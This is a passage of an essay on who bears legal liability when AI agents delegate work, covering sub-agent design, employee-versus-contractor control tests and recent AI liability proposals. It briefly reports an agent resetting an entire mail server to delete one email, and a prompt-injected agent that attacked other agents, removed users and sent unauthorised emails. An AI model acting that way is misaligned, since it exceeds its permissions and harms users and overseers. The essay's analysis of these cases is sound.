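# Who Is Responsible When AI Agents Delegate: Control Tests and Nondelegable Duties

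## How do AI agents delegate work, and who stands behind them?

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing steps and using tools. Users of older programs specified each action. According to *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, people now hand over more, setting the goal and letting the system choose the means. In the paper's example, a traveller asks for a flight home that lands before a daughter's recital, and for a dentist appointment to be moved if the two clash. The traveller does not specify which sites to search or what to write to the dentist.

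Many agents also delegate parts of their work. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in 2026, describes an emerging design in which one agent takes a request, splits it and gives the pieces to specialised agents, often from different companies. If one of those agents causes harm, its action may be several steps removed from any human decision. An AI agent has no assets, as Cheong and colleagues observe, so unless a person or company pays for the damage, the victim bears the loss.

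Courts have long faced a similar problem with firms that act through other people. A firm is usually liable for the wrongs of an employee but not for those of an independent contractor, and the difference depends largely on who had the right to control how the work was done. Deciding whether that approach can apply to software requires knowing what one program gives another when it delegates, and what it keeps.

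### Inside one system

An orchestrator is an agent that receives a task, divides it and hands out the parts. An AI sub-agent is an agent that receives a part from another agent. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe a typical arrangement in which a person or company gives the orchestrator a goal, the orchestrator distributes work to teams of specialised agents, and further agents on the same platform handle safety, security and compliance.

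Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documents the process in unusual detail. According to its *Subagents in the SDK*, a company that builds an application can define each type of sub-agent with a plain-language description of when to use it, standing instructions, a list of permitted tools and, optionally, a different model. This step is optional because the orchestrator comes with a general-purpose sub-agent. During a run, the orchestrator compares the task with the descriptions and determines when to start sub-agents and how many. A user can ask for a particular sub-agent by name, but the orchestrator still writes the instructions that the sub-agent receives.

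Sub-agents can start more sub-agents, so one request may produce a tree of agents. By default, Anthropic's software allows three layers below the orchestrator and twenty sub-agents at a time, with no limit on spending. OpenClaw, another agent product, allows five layers by default. Companies can lower these limits. They can also instruct the model to delegate less, but Anthropic warns that such an instruction only influences the model, whereas the software enforces a numerical limit whatever the model does.

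A sub-agent normally starts with an empty conversation. It receives its own standing instructions, the project's general instruction file, its tools, and a message in which the orchestrator describes the job. It does not receive the user's conversation with the orchestrator, the results of earlier tool calls, or the orchestrator's own standing instructions. If the user mentioned earlier that a parcel is fragile, the sub-agent that books the courier will have this information only if the orchestrator repeats it. The exception is a "fork", a sub-agent that copies the whole conversation so far.

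Sub-agents inherit permissions more freely than information. A sub-agent gets most of the orchestrator's tools unless someone restricts the list. It also inherits the permission mode, the setting that determines when the software must stop and ask a person. Anthropic lets a company choose a separate mode for a sub-agent. But if the user has put the main session into a mode that skips permission prompts, every sub-agent runs in that mode too, even if its own definition sets a stricter one. The user can therefore remove most human checks on the sub-agents by changing one setting.

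When permission prompts remain on, a sub-agent that needs permission triggers a request in the user's main session, labeled with the sub-agent's name. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, the grant also covers the orchestrator. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, no message from any agent counts as the user's consent to a pending request.

When the sub-agent finishes, it returns only its final message to the orchestrator. Its searches, drafts and failed attempts stay in a separate transcript, and the orchestrator may condense the message further before the user reads it. Anthropic's software scans each report for text that imitates system commands and neutralises or flags it, because a sub-agent may have read files or web pages that no person reviewed. The scan does not check whether the report is true, so an error that looks like an ordinary result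 will still reach the agents above it.

### Four kinds of handoff

All of this happens inside the system of one deployer, the company or person that uses an AI agent for its own purposes. The deployer can rewrite the sub-agent's instructions, take away its tools or stop it, even if another company supplies the underlying model. Handing work to a sub-agent inside one deployer's system is the simplest of four kinds of handoff that matter for liability.

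An agent can also transfer a whole task to another agent. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with a manager agent using specialist agents as helpers, where the manager keeps ownership of the reply to the user. In a transfer, "control moves to the specialist agent", as when a triage agent passes a customer to a billing agent, which answers from then on. Docker's *Handoff Tool* draws the same line between delegating a sub-task, where the first agent collects the result, and a handoff, where the second agent continues directly with the user. Engineers use "control" here to mean which program holds the conversation. Docker's handoff works only between agents in the same configuration file, and the deployer that wrote the file has as much power over the second agent as over the first. It would be a mistake for a court to read "control moves" in a product manual as a statement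 about the deployer's legal position.

The position changes when the receiving agent belongs to somebody else. The main standard for sending requests to such agents is the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, which Google launched in April 2025. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), and companies already use it in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones. Huawei's built-in phone assistant, for instance, uses it to hand long-running jobs to agents inside other companies' apps.

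Under A2A, an agent available for work publishes an "agent card", a structured file that lists what it can do, how to reach it and which organisation provides it. Another agent reads the card and sends a task, without a human matching them. The protocol's first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed cards so that the sender can check cryptographically whose card it is.

Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the A2A protocol treats the outside agent as opaque, so the sender cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan. The sender sees a task number and a series of states. The outside agent may accept the task and work on it, reject it, or pause to ask for more information or authorisation. The sender can answer those requests and can try to cancel a task that has not yet ended. If the outside agent calls on other services to do the job, A2A does not describe those calls.

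A tool call is narrower still. A tool is a program or outside service that an AI agent calls to fetch data or carry out an action, and the common standard for connecting to one is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), MCP links AI applications to tools and data, while A2A links independent agents to each other. An MCP request names a tool and fills in its inputs. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, the tool searches a set of documents and the only input is the search phrase. Each request is self-contained, so the tool doesn't need to store anything from the previous one. The caller decides exactly what to request, but it may have no more information about how a tool reaches its answer than about how an outside agent works.

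The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents because tools have well-defined inputs and outputs and perform specific functions. But Ghumare notes that the same server often does both jobs, and OpenAI's software lets a programmer wrap an entire agent as a tool that other agents can call. Whether a connection is labeled as a tool or an agent is therefore weak evidence of how much judgment the connected system exercises.

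### The people and companies behind a chain

Every agent and tool has at least one person or company behind it, and often several. The developer builds the model or the agent software, though one business may train the model and another turn it into a product. The host runs the software on its computers. The deployer uses the agent for its own purposes, and the user, who may be the deployer's employee or customer, types the request. If the chain extends outside the deployer's system, it also includes tool providers and the outside operators who run the agents that accept the work.

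One company can hold several of these positions, and the arrangement can vary for the same product. OpenAI offers a service in which it runs the agent and saves the agent's progress, and a software kit for running the agent inside the customer's own application. A customer might give both versions the same job and notice little difference, but OpenAI is the host in the first case, and the customer or its cloud provider is the host in the second.

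Cheong and colleagues regard the number of parties behind an AI agent as a serious obstacle to applying the law of agency. That law assumes one principal and one agent, but trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an AI agent does. The user can neither see nor change most of those influences, and has no contract with most of the companies responsible for them. Cheong and colleagues concede that human arrangements also involve organisations and intermediaries, and that the law handles them by treating each link as a separate principal-agent pair. The same approach could work for chains of software if someone can identify the links, which may be hard. Srinivasan points out that when an orchestrator selects other agents during a run, no human has chosen the combination, and the deployer may not know which outside agents took part. She adds that exchanges between agents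 mostly go unlogged, which creates a problem of proof as well as a legal one.

### A little tort law

Tort law lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm without relying on a contract. In most accident cases, fault means negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's tort even though the paying party did nothing wrong. Under respondeat superior, an employer is vicariously liable for torts its employees commit within the scope of their employment. A firm is usually not liable for the torts of an independent contractor it hires, meaning someone who agrees to produce a result and decides how to reach it.

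Gabison and Xian note that courts look at the contract and the control exercised to decide what kind of relationship exists. They also distinguish vicarious liability from a firm's liability for its own carelessness, such as choosing a worker without proper checks or failing to supervise one. A firm that isn't liable for a contractor's mistake may still owe damages for choosing that contractor carelessly.

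The word "agent" is confusing here because it had a legal meaning before engineers applied it to software. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. An AI agent is software, and calling it an agent does not determine its legal status. Similarly, an AI sub-agent is not a legal subagent, which is a person whom a legal agent appoints to do the agent's work and for whose conduct the agent is responsible to the principal.

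### The battery shipment

In a hypothetical case, a retailer, R, uses a purchasing agent to buy stock and handle returns. The agent runs on a model from a developer, D. Customers have returned some lithium batteries, and the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent to ship them. The sub-agent finds and engages a freight-booking agent operated by another company, F. F's agent needs the batteries' hazard class, which tells carriers how to handle them, so it calls a classification tool run by a fourth company, T. The tool returns the wrong class. The batteries are shipped and stored under that class, causing a fire that destroys $400,000 of the warehouse owner's goods.

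Three of the four kinds of handoff occur in the chain. No agent transfers the whole of its task.

| Handoff | Kind | What passes | Who runs the receiving software |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Purchasing agent to shipping sub-agent | Sub-agent inside one system | Written instructions down, a final report back | R |
| Shipping sub-agent to freight-booking agent | Request to an outside agent | A task out, status and a booking back | F |
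| Freight-booking agent to classification tool | Tool call | Details of the goods out, a hazard class back | T |

The warehouse owner has no contract with R, D, F or T, so a claim against any of them would have to rest on tort or statute. T's tool produced the wrong class, and F's agent relied on it. The shipment was entirely R's business, but the sub-agent that engaged F ran on D's model. No employee of R helped choose F, and R's managers may never have heard of T before the fire.

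## How do courts tell an employee from an independent contractor?

Suppose a person, not a program, had arranged the battery shipment for the retailer R. If R's shipping clerk had carelessly sent the batteries under the wrong hazard class, R would owe the warehouse owner for the fire, even if R had trained and supervised the clerk well. If R had instead paid a freight consultant a fixed fee to get the batteries to their destination, and the consultant had made the same mistake, the warehouse owner could usually claim only from the consultant. There are exceptions, notably nondelegable duties, but R's liability usually depends on whether a court classifies the person who did the work as an employee or an independent contractor.

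According to *A Third Category for Rideshare Drivers* (Reyes, 2023), the court first asks whether the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee, and then whether the wrongful act fell within the scope of that employment.

### The right to control

Many US courts take the test from the Restatements of Agency, summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. A Restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it. Under § 7.07 in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a legal agent counts as an employee if the principal "controls or has the right to control the manner and means" by which the agent works. The agent can be unpaid. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* gives an example of an independent contractor: an electrician who comes to fix a shop's lights, sets the hours and the fee, and brings the tools. The shopkeeper can insist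 on working lights but has no say in how the electrician wires them.

Because the right to control is enough, a firm can be an employer without ever giving an order. In 1922 a California court asked whether the worker would have had to obey if the firm had given instructions. A worker who knows that the firm can step in, or end the job, will usually work as the firm wants without waiting for orders. A test based only on the control the firm actually exercised would also let it escape liability by neglecting to supervise.

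Courts read the contract closely because it is often the best evidence of who held the right to control the work. They do not have to accept its label for the relationship, because otherwise a hirer and a worker could agree on a label that defeats a third party's claim. *Falconi v. Coombs & Coombs, Inc* (Ridgely, 2006) concerned a mechanic who sought compensation for an injury at work. The service station had recorded his pay in a notebook under "Subcontractor" and reported him to the tax authorities as contract labour. But it paid him $80 a day however much he finished, chose the order in which he repaired cars, and supplied his uniform and the hydraulic lift. The Delaware Supreme Court held that he was an employee. The owner sincerely believed otherwise, but that belief mattered only as evidence of whether the owner had taken control and the mechanic had submitted to it.

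### The ten factors

Ridgely reached this result using the ten factors listed in § 220(2) of the previous Restatement, the *Restatement of the Law (Second) Agency* (1958), which still called the employer a "master" and the employee a "servant". Courts in many states continue to use these factors.

| Factor in § 220(2) | How it usually counts |
| :- | :- |
| (a) Control over details that the agreement allows | Power over when, where and how to work points to employment |
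| (b) Distinct occupation or business | A worker with a separate business looks like a contractor |
| (c) Local custom | Employment is likelier if people in the area usually do such work under direction, and less likely if specialists do it unsupervised |
| (d) Skill | Work that needs little training points to employment; high skill points the other way, but weakly |
| (e) Tools and workplace | A hirer who supplies costly equipment normally expects to direct its use |
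| (f) Length of the relationship | A worker on a short job is less likely to submit to control over details |
| (g) Method of payment | Pay by the hour or week suggests employment, and pay by the job suggests a contractor |
| (h) Hirer's regular business | Work at the centre of the hirer's business points to employment |
| (i) The parties' belief | It counts as evidence of control, not as a decision about status |
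| (j) Whether the hirer is in business | A company is a likelier employer than a householder |

The list is open-ended and assigns no weights. More fundamentally, Harper (2015) points out in *Focusing the Multifactor Test for Employee Status* that because control is the first item, it is unclear whether the other nine are evidence of a right to control or can make someone an employee without it.

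### A newspaper carrier's collision

In 1986 Frank Frausto was delivering the *Arizona Republic* when his car collided with William Santiago's motorcycle. Santiago sued Frausto and the publisher, Phoenix Newspapers. Frausto's contract described him as an independent contractor, and two lower courts ruled for the publisher without a trial. Writing for the Arizona Supreme Court in *Santiago v. Phoenix Newspapers, Inc.*, Judge Grant (1990) reviewed the facts under eight headings based on § 220.

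The publisher controlled where Frausto collected the papers, when he had to finish and which addresses he served, and it required him to bag and band the papers. It did little supervision in practice, but the contract allowed it to send an employee along on the route. Frausto said that he followed his supervisor's directions, even about leaving a paper where a customer preferred, and that he could lose the job if he refused.

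Most of the other facts also favoured Santiago. Frausto had no delivery business and did not buy papers to resell at a profit or loss. The work took no special training, and he could send a substitute on no more than a quarter of delivery days. His flat weekly pay stayed the same when the publisher added addresses. The publisher could dismiss him at once for failing to give "satisfactory service", a phrase that Grant thought set no effective standard. She also considered home delivery critical to a local daily, perhaps the core of its business.

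Some facts favoured the publisher. Frausto supplied the car, bags and rubber bands, he was free to deliver for other publications, and nobody withheld tax from his pay. Grant held only that a jury could reasonably find that he was an employee, which meant the publisher could not win without a trial.

Judge Vigil (2010), in *Korba v. Atlantic Circulation, Inc*, reached the opposite result in a New Mexico case with several layers of contractors. Atlantic processed magazine subscriptions and contracted with sales managers, who hired their own crews to find customers. Fifteen crew members were travelling in an overloaded vehicle when a tyre blew out. Two died, and two who were hurt joined the lawsuit. The sellers carried identification cards with Atlantic's name, and customers made out their cheques to Atlantic. But the managers decided whom to hire and where and when to sell, and they could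 also sell for other companies. Vigil treated the cards and cheques as incidental to processing subscriptions and found the contractor agreements persuasive, though not decisive. He upheld a judgment for Atlantic that had been granted without a trial.

Working through an intermediary does not always protect a company from liability. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Howard v. Dallas Morning News, Inc* (1996), the claimants had evidence that a newspaper controlled some details of how its distributor's carrier worked, and the court left the question to a jury. Courts apply separate rules to workers whom one employer lends to another.

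### Workers whom nobody directs

Taken literally, a test of control over details would exclude many people whom everyone regards as employees. Harper notes that the Institute recognised this problem in its 1958 comments, where it said that employees could include ship captains, full-time cooks, travelling salesmen, managers of large corporations, and skilled artisans whose employers have neither the knowledge nor the wish to interfere with their methods. In its 2006 comments, the Institute concedes that an employer's right of control over a captain or a senior executive may be "attenuated".

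One answer is that a shipowner who cannot navigate still has the right to control the captain. The owner can choose the voyage, forbid a dangerous route and replace the captain at the next port. The test concerns the owner's rights rather than competence, so it doesn't matter that the owner would be foolish to direct the steering in a storm.

Harper prefers the explanation in the Restatement of Employment Law, which he helped to draft. It says a person is also an employee if the firm "otherwise effectively prevents the individual from rendering services as an independent businessperson". An independent businessperson decides, for their own benefit, whether to hire assistants, buy equipment or take on other customers. A captain may have complete command of the ship but make none of those decisions for their own benefit. Harper argues that most of the traditional factors, including who owns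 the tools and who sets the hours, help to show whether a person is working as an independent businessperson. A court hearing an accident claim does not have to follow the employment Restatement, but its test explains why captains count as employees better than a test of day-to-day direction does.

### Reid and Darden

The US Supreme Court has had two good opportunities to rank the factors but did not do so in either case. Both cases concerned federal statutes that use the word "employee" without a useful definition.

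In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a charity and a sculptor named Reid both claimed the copyright in a sculpture about homelessness. Under the Copyright Act, an employer owns the copyright in what its employees create as part of their jobs. The Court assumed that Congress meant "employee" in its ordinary common-law sense. It began with the hiring party's right to control the manner and means of the work, then added twelve other factors. Some resemble those in § 220(2), but others are new, such as the worker's tax treatment and the hirer's right to assign additional projects. The charity had influenced the design, but Reid worked in his own studio with his own tools, on a single commission that took less than two months. The Court held that he was an independent contractor.

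In *Nationwide Mutual v. Darden* (1992), an insurance agent who had lost his retirement benefits sued under ERISA, the federal law on benefit plans. The court of appeals had used a broader definition of "employee" based on the purposes of that law. The Supreme Court rejected that definition, adopted the *Reid* list and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply the list.

Harper criticises the Court for stating that no single factor is decisive, not even giving control priority, and never explaining why it chose these factors. He argues that without an ultimate question to answer, a judge can count or rank the factors without revealing the real reason for the decision. He cites Judge Richard Posner's suspicion that appellate judges devise such tests to give trial judges discretion over issues they themselves would rather avoid. The accident cases support part of this complaint. *Santiago*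 and *Korba* can be reconciled, because the newspaper dealt directly with its carrier and Atlantic did not deal directly with its sellers, but neither decision establishes how many factors are enough. Since vicarious liability for accidents is mostly state law, *Reid* and *Darden* would not bind a state court hearing the warehouse owner's claim.

### Wage laws use the same word differently

The Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets the federal minimum wage and overtime rules, defines "employ" to include allowing someone to work. Courts therefore apply an "economic reality" test, asking whether workers depend economically on the firm or are in business for themselves. Harper doubts that this test is any clearer than the common-law one, since it relies on many of the same factors.

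California and several other states use a stricter test, called the ABC test, in some of their wage or unemployment insurance laws. The worker counts as an employee unless the firm proves that the worker (A) is free from the firm's control, (B) does work outside the firm's usual business, and (C) has an established independent trade. A delivery company could give up all control over its drivers and still fail (B), because delivery is its usual business.

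The federal test is about to change again. On 19 November 2026 the Labor Department announced a final rule to replace its 2024 regulation, which listed six factors without ranking them. According to *DOL finalizes independent contractor rule, easing advisor classification fears* (Randall, 2026), the new rule has five factors and treats control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss as "core". If both core factors support the same classification, the Department considers that classification substantially likely to be correct. Requiring workers to comply with the law does not by itself count as control. The Department took a similar approach in a rule from the last days of the first Trump administration. The Biden administration withdrew that rule, but a Texas federal court reinstated it. Enforcement staff had already stopped applying the 2024 regulation in May 2025.

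The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) applies the new analysis to three federal labour statutes. The rule takes effect on 22 January 2027, according to WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026), which also reports the Department's caution that "actual practice matters". Accident law gives more weight to a power that the firm has but does not use. The Department says the rule does not change the tests under other federal laws or override state law, so a company that relies on it to classify its drivers for overtime has not settled who pays when one of them hits a pedestrian.

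Courts often treat employee status as the same question in labour and accident cases. Reyes objects that "employee" in a labour statute identifies workers who deserve certain protections, while in an accident case it means that an injured stranger should be able to recover from the firm. Fairness might require a minimum wage for rideshare drivers without requiring the company to pay for their collisions, or the reverse. Because the word is the same, judges cite precedents from one field in the other and overlook the different policies behind them.

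The courts in Ridgely and Grant both borrowed in this way. The Ridgely court applied a list designed mainly for accident claims to workers' compensation. The Grant court relied on compensation cases about woodcutters and taxi drivers to decide how central newspaper delivery was to the publisher's business. Borrowing does little harm when the point is purely factual, such as who could give orders. It is riskier when the earlier court stretched the definition of employee to protect a vulnerable worker, because that reason has nothing to do with a stranger's injury.

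Even laws about workers can differ on who counts as an employee. FindLaw's *Recent Decisions in Vizcaino v. Microsoft Corp. Redefine the Term “Employee”* describes newspaper carriers whom the tax authorities had reclassified as employees. A federal appeals court still upheld their exclusion from the company's retirement plans because they had signed contracts that ruled out benefits.

### Scope of employment, detours and frolics

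An employer is not liable for everything an employee does. Under § 7.07(2), employees act within the scope of employment when they perform assigned work or engage in conduct subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they follow an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. According to Employer-Employee Law's *Section 23 Restatement (Second) of Agency* (2008), the more detailed test in the 1958 Restatement required the employee to be doing the kind of work they were hired to do, substantially within authorised limits of time and place, and at least partly to serve the employer.

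Lawyers call a small departure from the job a detour and a large one a frolic. The word "frolic" comes from an English case of 1834, *Joel v Morison*, in which the judge said a master would not be liable for a servant on "a frolic of his own". If R's van driver hits a cyclist while going two streets out of the way for coffee, R will probably be liable, but probably not if the driver has abandoned the round to visit a friend in another city. No fixed distance separates a detour from a frolic, and courts also consider how long the departure lasted and what it was for.

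Disobedience alone does not take an employee outside the scope of employment. Reyes quotes a treatise for the rule that an act can further the employer's business even if the employer expressly forbade it. If R had told its clerk never to ship batteries without checking the hazard class twice, and the clerk skipped the second check to meet a deadline, R would still be liable.

Commuting usually falls outside the scope of employment. In *Carnes v. Phoenix Newspapers, Inc* (2011), a carrier for the same publisher as in *Santiago* struck and killed a cyclist while driving home fifteen minutes after her last delivery. An Arizona appeals court held that the publisher could not be vicariously liable, even though carriers had to use their own vehicles for the work. The Arizona Supreme Court ruled similarly in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc*, where an employee on an out-of-town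 assignment caused a crash in his free time. The employer had no control over how he spent the evening.

### Why should a blameless employer pay?

Lawyers have defended respondeat superior on different grounds over the centuries. Reyes quotes an 1890 essay that appeals to fairness, arguing that a person who has someone else do a job has no right to shirk responsibility for the harm it causes. Modern writers tend to give more practical reasons.

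An employer can prevent harm through how it selects, trains and equips its workers and sets their pace, and liability for accidents gives it a reason to do these things well. This also helps to explain the contractor rule, since a hirer who does not control how the work is done has fewer ways to prevent a careless act. A victim who can prove that the employer was careless can already sue it for negligence. Vicarious liability also encourages care where carelessness is hard to prove, for instance when a delivery schedule is slightly too tight but no court would call it negligent.

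Another justification is enterprise risk. A company with a hundred vans on the road will have some collisions, however careful it is, and they are as much a cost of the business as fuel. In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley develops a version she calls cost-benefit internalization, under which principals should not escape the consequences of choosing to use agents. This reasoning fits the limits on scope, because a clerk's weekend accidents are not a cost of R's business. It also fits ship captains, who create risks in the course of the owner's business whether or not anyone directs them.

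Enterprise risk fits the contractor rule less well, because R profits from the shipment whether a clerk or a consultant arranges it. A defender of the rule can answer that the consultant also runs an enterprise, and can buy insurance and include the cost in the fee. That answer works only if the consultant actually has insurance or assets.

The legal reference entry *Respondeat Superior* also justifies employer liability on the ground that employers are more likely than their workers to be able to pay, which gives victims a better chance of recovering their losses. This explains why victims sue the company and not just the driver, but not why liability stops at contractors and frolics, since a wealthy company could pay for those accidents too.

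## Can a test made for people apply to software?

A court can make R pay for a shipping clerk's mistake under respondeat superior only if it finds that the clerk committed a tort. If R's shipping sub-agent makes the same mistake, no worker has committed a tort, because a program cannot agree to work for R, owes the warehouse owner no duty of care, and cannot be a defendant. On this view, the control test does not apply, because it decides who pays for a worker's tort.

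In its comments to the 2006 Restatement, the American Law Institute described computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. It said a program cannot be a principal or an agent, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

The weakest part of the objection is probably that nobody can sue a program. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), a man driving carelessly at work injured his wife. New York law at the time did not let her sue him, but the state's highest court, in an opinion by Benjamin Cardozo, let her recover from his employer because he had still committed a wrong, even if he was immune from a claim for it.

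Consent is a more serious obstacle, because a legal agent has to agree to act for the principal. But the requirement arguably exists to stop the law from forcing people to act for others, and a program has no freedom to protect. The hardest obstacle to overcome is that a program owes no duty of care. Negligence is the breach of such a duty, and only a legal person can owe one. Cardozo could overlook the husband's immunity because the husband had breached his duty to drive carefully, whereas R's sub-agent has no duty to breach.

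### The UK Legal Statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce endorsed the objection in its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published on 7 July 2026. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce has the support of the Ministry of Justice, and its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls is the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. Six lawyers wrote the Statement after a public consultation. It deals only with private law and covers harm that nobody caused deliberately.

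The Statement is not law, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) cites the taskforce's warning against relying on it in any specific case. The Statement may still carry weight in court. English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, and few AI liability cases have reached the English courts. A judge who hears one of the first will have little other guidance on the precise point.

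The taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous" and starts from the premise that it has no legal personality. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is liable for the harm. Because an AI system is not a legal person, nobody can be vicariously liable for it. The taskforce took this view in its draft and kept it after the consultation.

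An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker writes that the analysis is the same as in any other case about a member of staff. A party with a nondelegable duty, such as a hospital treating patients, remains liable when it uses AI to perform that duty. Outside those situations, a victim without a contract will usually have to prove negligence. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting, reports that a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is mostly unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee.

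Under this approach, R's liability for the fire would depend on what its staff did. If a court found that an R employee was careless to let the purchasing agent ship dangerous goods without human approval, R would be vicariously liable for the employee in the ordinary way. If everyone at R had taken reasonable care and the sub-agent still made the mistake, R would owe nothing in negligence, although it would have owed the full $400,000 if a well-trained clerk had made the same mistake.

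### Is control too widely spread?

Cheong and colleagues object to the doctrine on other grounds that would remain even if a court overlooked personhood. One is that trainers, hosts, developers and users share control of an AI agent through the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the standing instructions, the tools, the safety filters and the surrounding code. A third party can bribe or persuade a human agent but cannot directly alter the agent's reasoning. With an AI agent, the provider forms the reasoning through training, and an outsider can redirect it by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads.

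This describes the technology well, but it proves less about the control test than it first appears to. Schools and former employers shaped the habits of R's clerk, but no court would say they control the clerk's work. The test concerns the power to direct the job, and R, as the deployer, has much of that power over its sub-agent. Cheong and colleagues mostly have in mind an individual user, and a company that builds its own agent on a bought model is in a much stronger position to direct it.

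Unlike a clerk's old school, however, a developer that hosts the model may be able to change the model's habits overnight and block an instruction halfway through a job. D might therefore have some power over R's work while it is going on, which would make it hard to apply a test for identifying a single controller.

Cheong and colleagues also argue that the scope-of-employment limit does not fit AI agents, because courts apply it by looking at foreseeable mistakes and personal motives. Whether an act falls within that scope can depend on the job. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), the government had to pay after a drunken sailor, returning to his ship, opened valves and damaged a drydock. The same drunkenness might put a truck driver outside the scope of employment. AI agents do not get drunk or tired, and they have no private errands for a court to consider.

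If a program has no private errands, a court has fewer reasons to find that it was on a frolic. In most cases, this makes it easier to decide whether an act fell within the scope of employment, usually in the victim's favour. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. An employee who did this would be doing assigned work very badly, and the employer would be liable.

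The test is harder to apply to hijacked agents. In another example, an outsider placed instructions in a document that the agent treated as authoritative, and the agent went on to attack other agents, remove users and send unauthorised emails. A clerk deceived by a fraudster is usually still doing the employer's work. An agent that has adopted a stranger's whole agenda looks more like an employee who has started working for someone else, except that the agent never chose to. Existing cases on scope of employment offer little guidance on this situation.

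Cheong and colleagues also argue that liability cannot deter an AI agent, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. This is a good reason not to make the program a defendant, but a much weaker reason not to make a company pay, because respondeat superior has always worked mainly by putting pressure on the employer. They accept this when they describe the intuition behind the doctrine, that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk, as "sound". They mainly criticize proposals to hold AI providers liable as employers of their agents. A deployer such as R, which sets the task and takes the profit, is easier to compare with an employer than D is.

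### Treating the program as if it were a worker

One response to the personhood objection is to hold firms liable as employers even though an AI system is not a person. An expert group set up by the European Commission proposed this in its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. Under the proposal, a firm that uses autonomous technology in a way that is functionally equivalent to employing human auxiliaries (helpers who carry out its work) would be liable to the same extent as it would be for those helpers. The group considered it unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality.

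The argument is based on equal treatment of victims. A patient injured by a hospital's surgical robot should not be worse off than one injured by a comparable error by the hospital's surgeon. The warehouse owner could make the same argument about R, because the owner had no part in R's decision to replace a clerk with software.

The group proposed comparing performance as a substitute for the missing tort. A court would begin with the standard it expects of a human helper. Once the technology outperforms people, the court would compare it with other available technology that the firm could reasonably have used. For the battery shipment, the court would ask whether a careful shipping clerk would have engaged F and accepted the hazard class without a further check. It would not need to determine what the model "intended". In this respect, the test resembles negligence law, which already judges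 people mainly by their outward conduct.

Cheong and colleagues doubt that any suitable standard exists. Licensing, professional codes and malpractice cases have established what is expected of a competent lawyer or surgeon, but nothing comparable exists for AI agents. Benchmark scores rank models but do not show how much care was legally due. The expert group's approach avoids this problem for jobs that people also do, such as booking freight. It helps less when no person could do the work, such as comparing thousands of carriers in a few seconds, or when machines have come to outperform people. The court would then need evidence about rival systems, and the trial would start to resemble a dispute over a defective product.

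Cheong and colleagues also raise uneven reliability, which seems a smaller problem. An agent may complete a task on one run and fail on the next, but a single failure can be enough for liability, as when a driver with a perfect record makes one careless turn.

A bigger weakness is that "the same liability as for a human helper" varies by country and by type of worker. In Germany, an employer can often avoid tort liability for a worker by proving that it chose and supervised the worker carefully. English and American employers have no such defence. In the United States, the proposal would also apply the distinction between employees and contractors to software, so R's liability would depend on whether the human equivalent of its sub-agent is a shipping clerk or an independent freight consultant. Functional equivalence therefore overcomes the personhood objection but leaves open which kind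 of worker the software resembles.

The European Union has not enacted the proposal. The Commission's later draft AI Liability Directive would mainly have made fault easier to prove, and the EU has since dropped it, as Mishcon de Reya notes.

### Applying the test only between companies

The other reply leaves the software's legal status as it is. R, F, T and D are companies, which can make agreements, owe duties and be sued. A court can ask whether R had the right to control how F did its work, and treat what their programs did as evidence about that relationship.

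The closest American example is a discrimination case, *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software, all at the screening stage. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an employer's agent. He filed a fuller complaint the next month.

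Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether a software vendor could be an employer's agent under the federal discrimination statutes. Before the hearing, she asked the parties in *Notice of Questions* (Lin, 2024) whether Mobley had alleged that Workday's tools took part in decisions or only automated criteria that employers had set. On 12 July 2024 she ruled that he had alleged that the tools took part in decisions. According to *Mobley v. Workday* (See and Tyman, 2024), she found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday "their traditional function of rejecting candidates". She contrasted this with spreadsheets and email systems, to which nobody delegates responsibility. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency.

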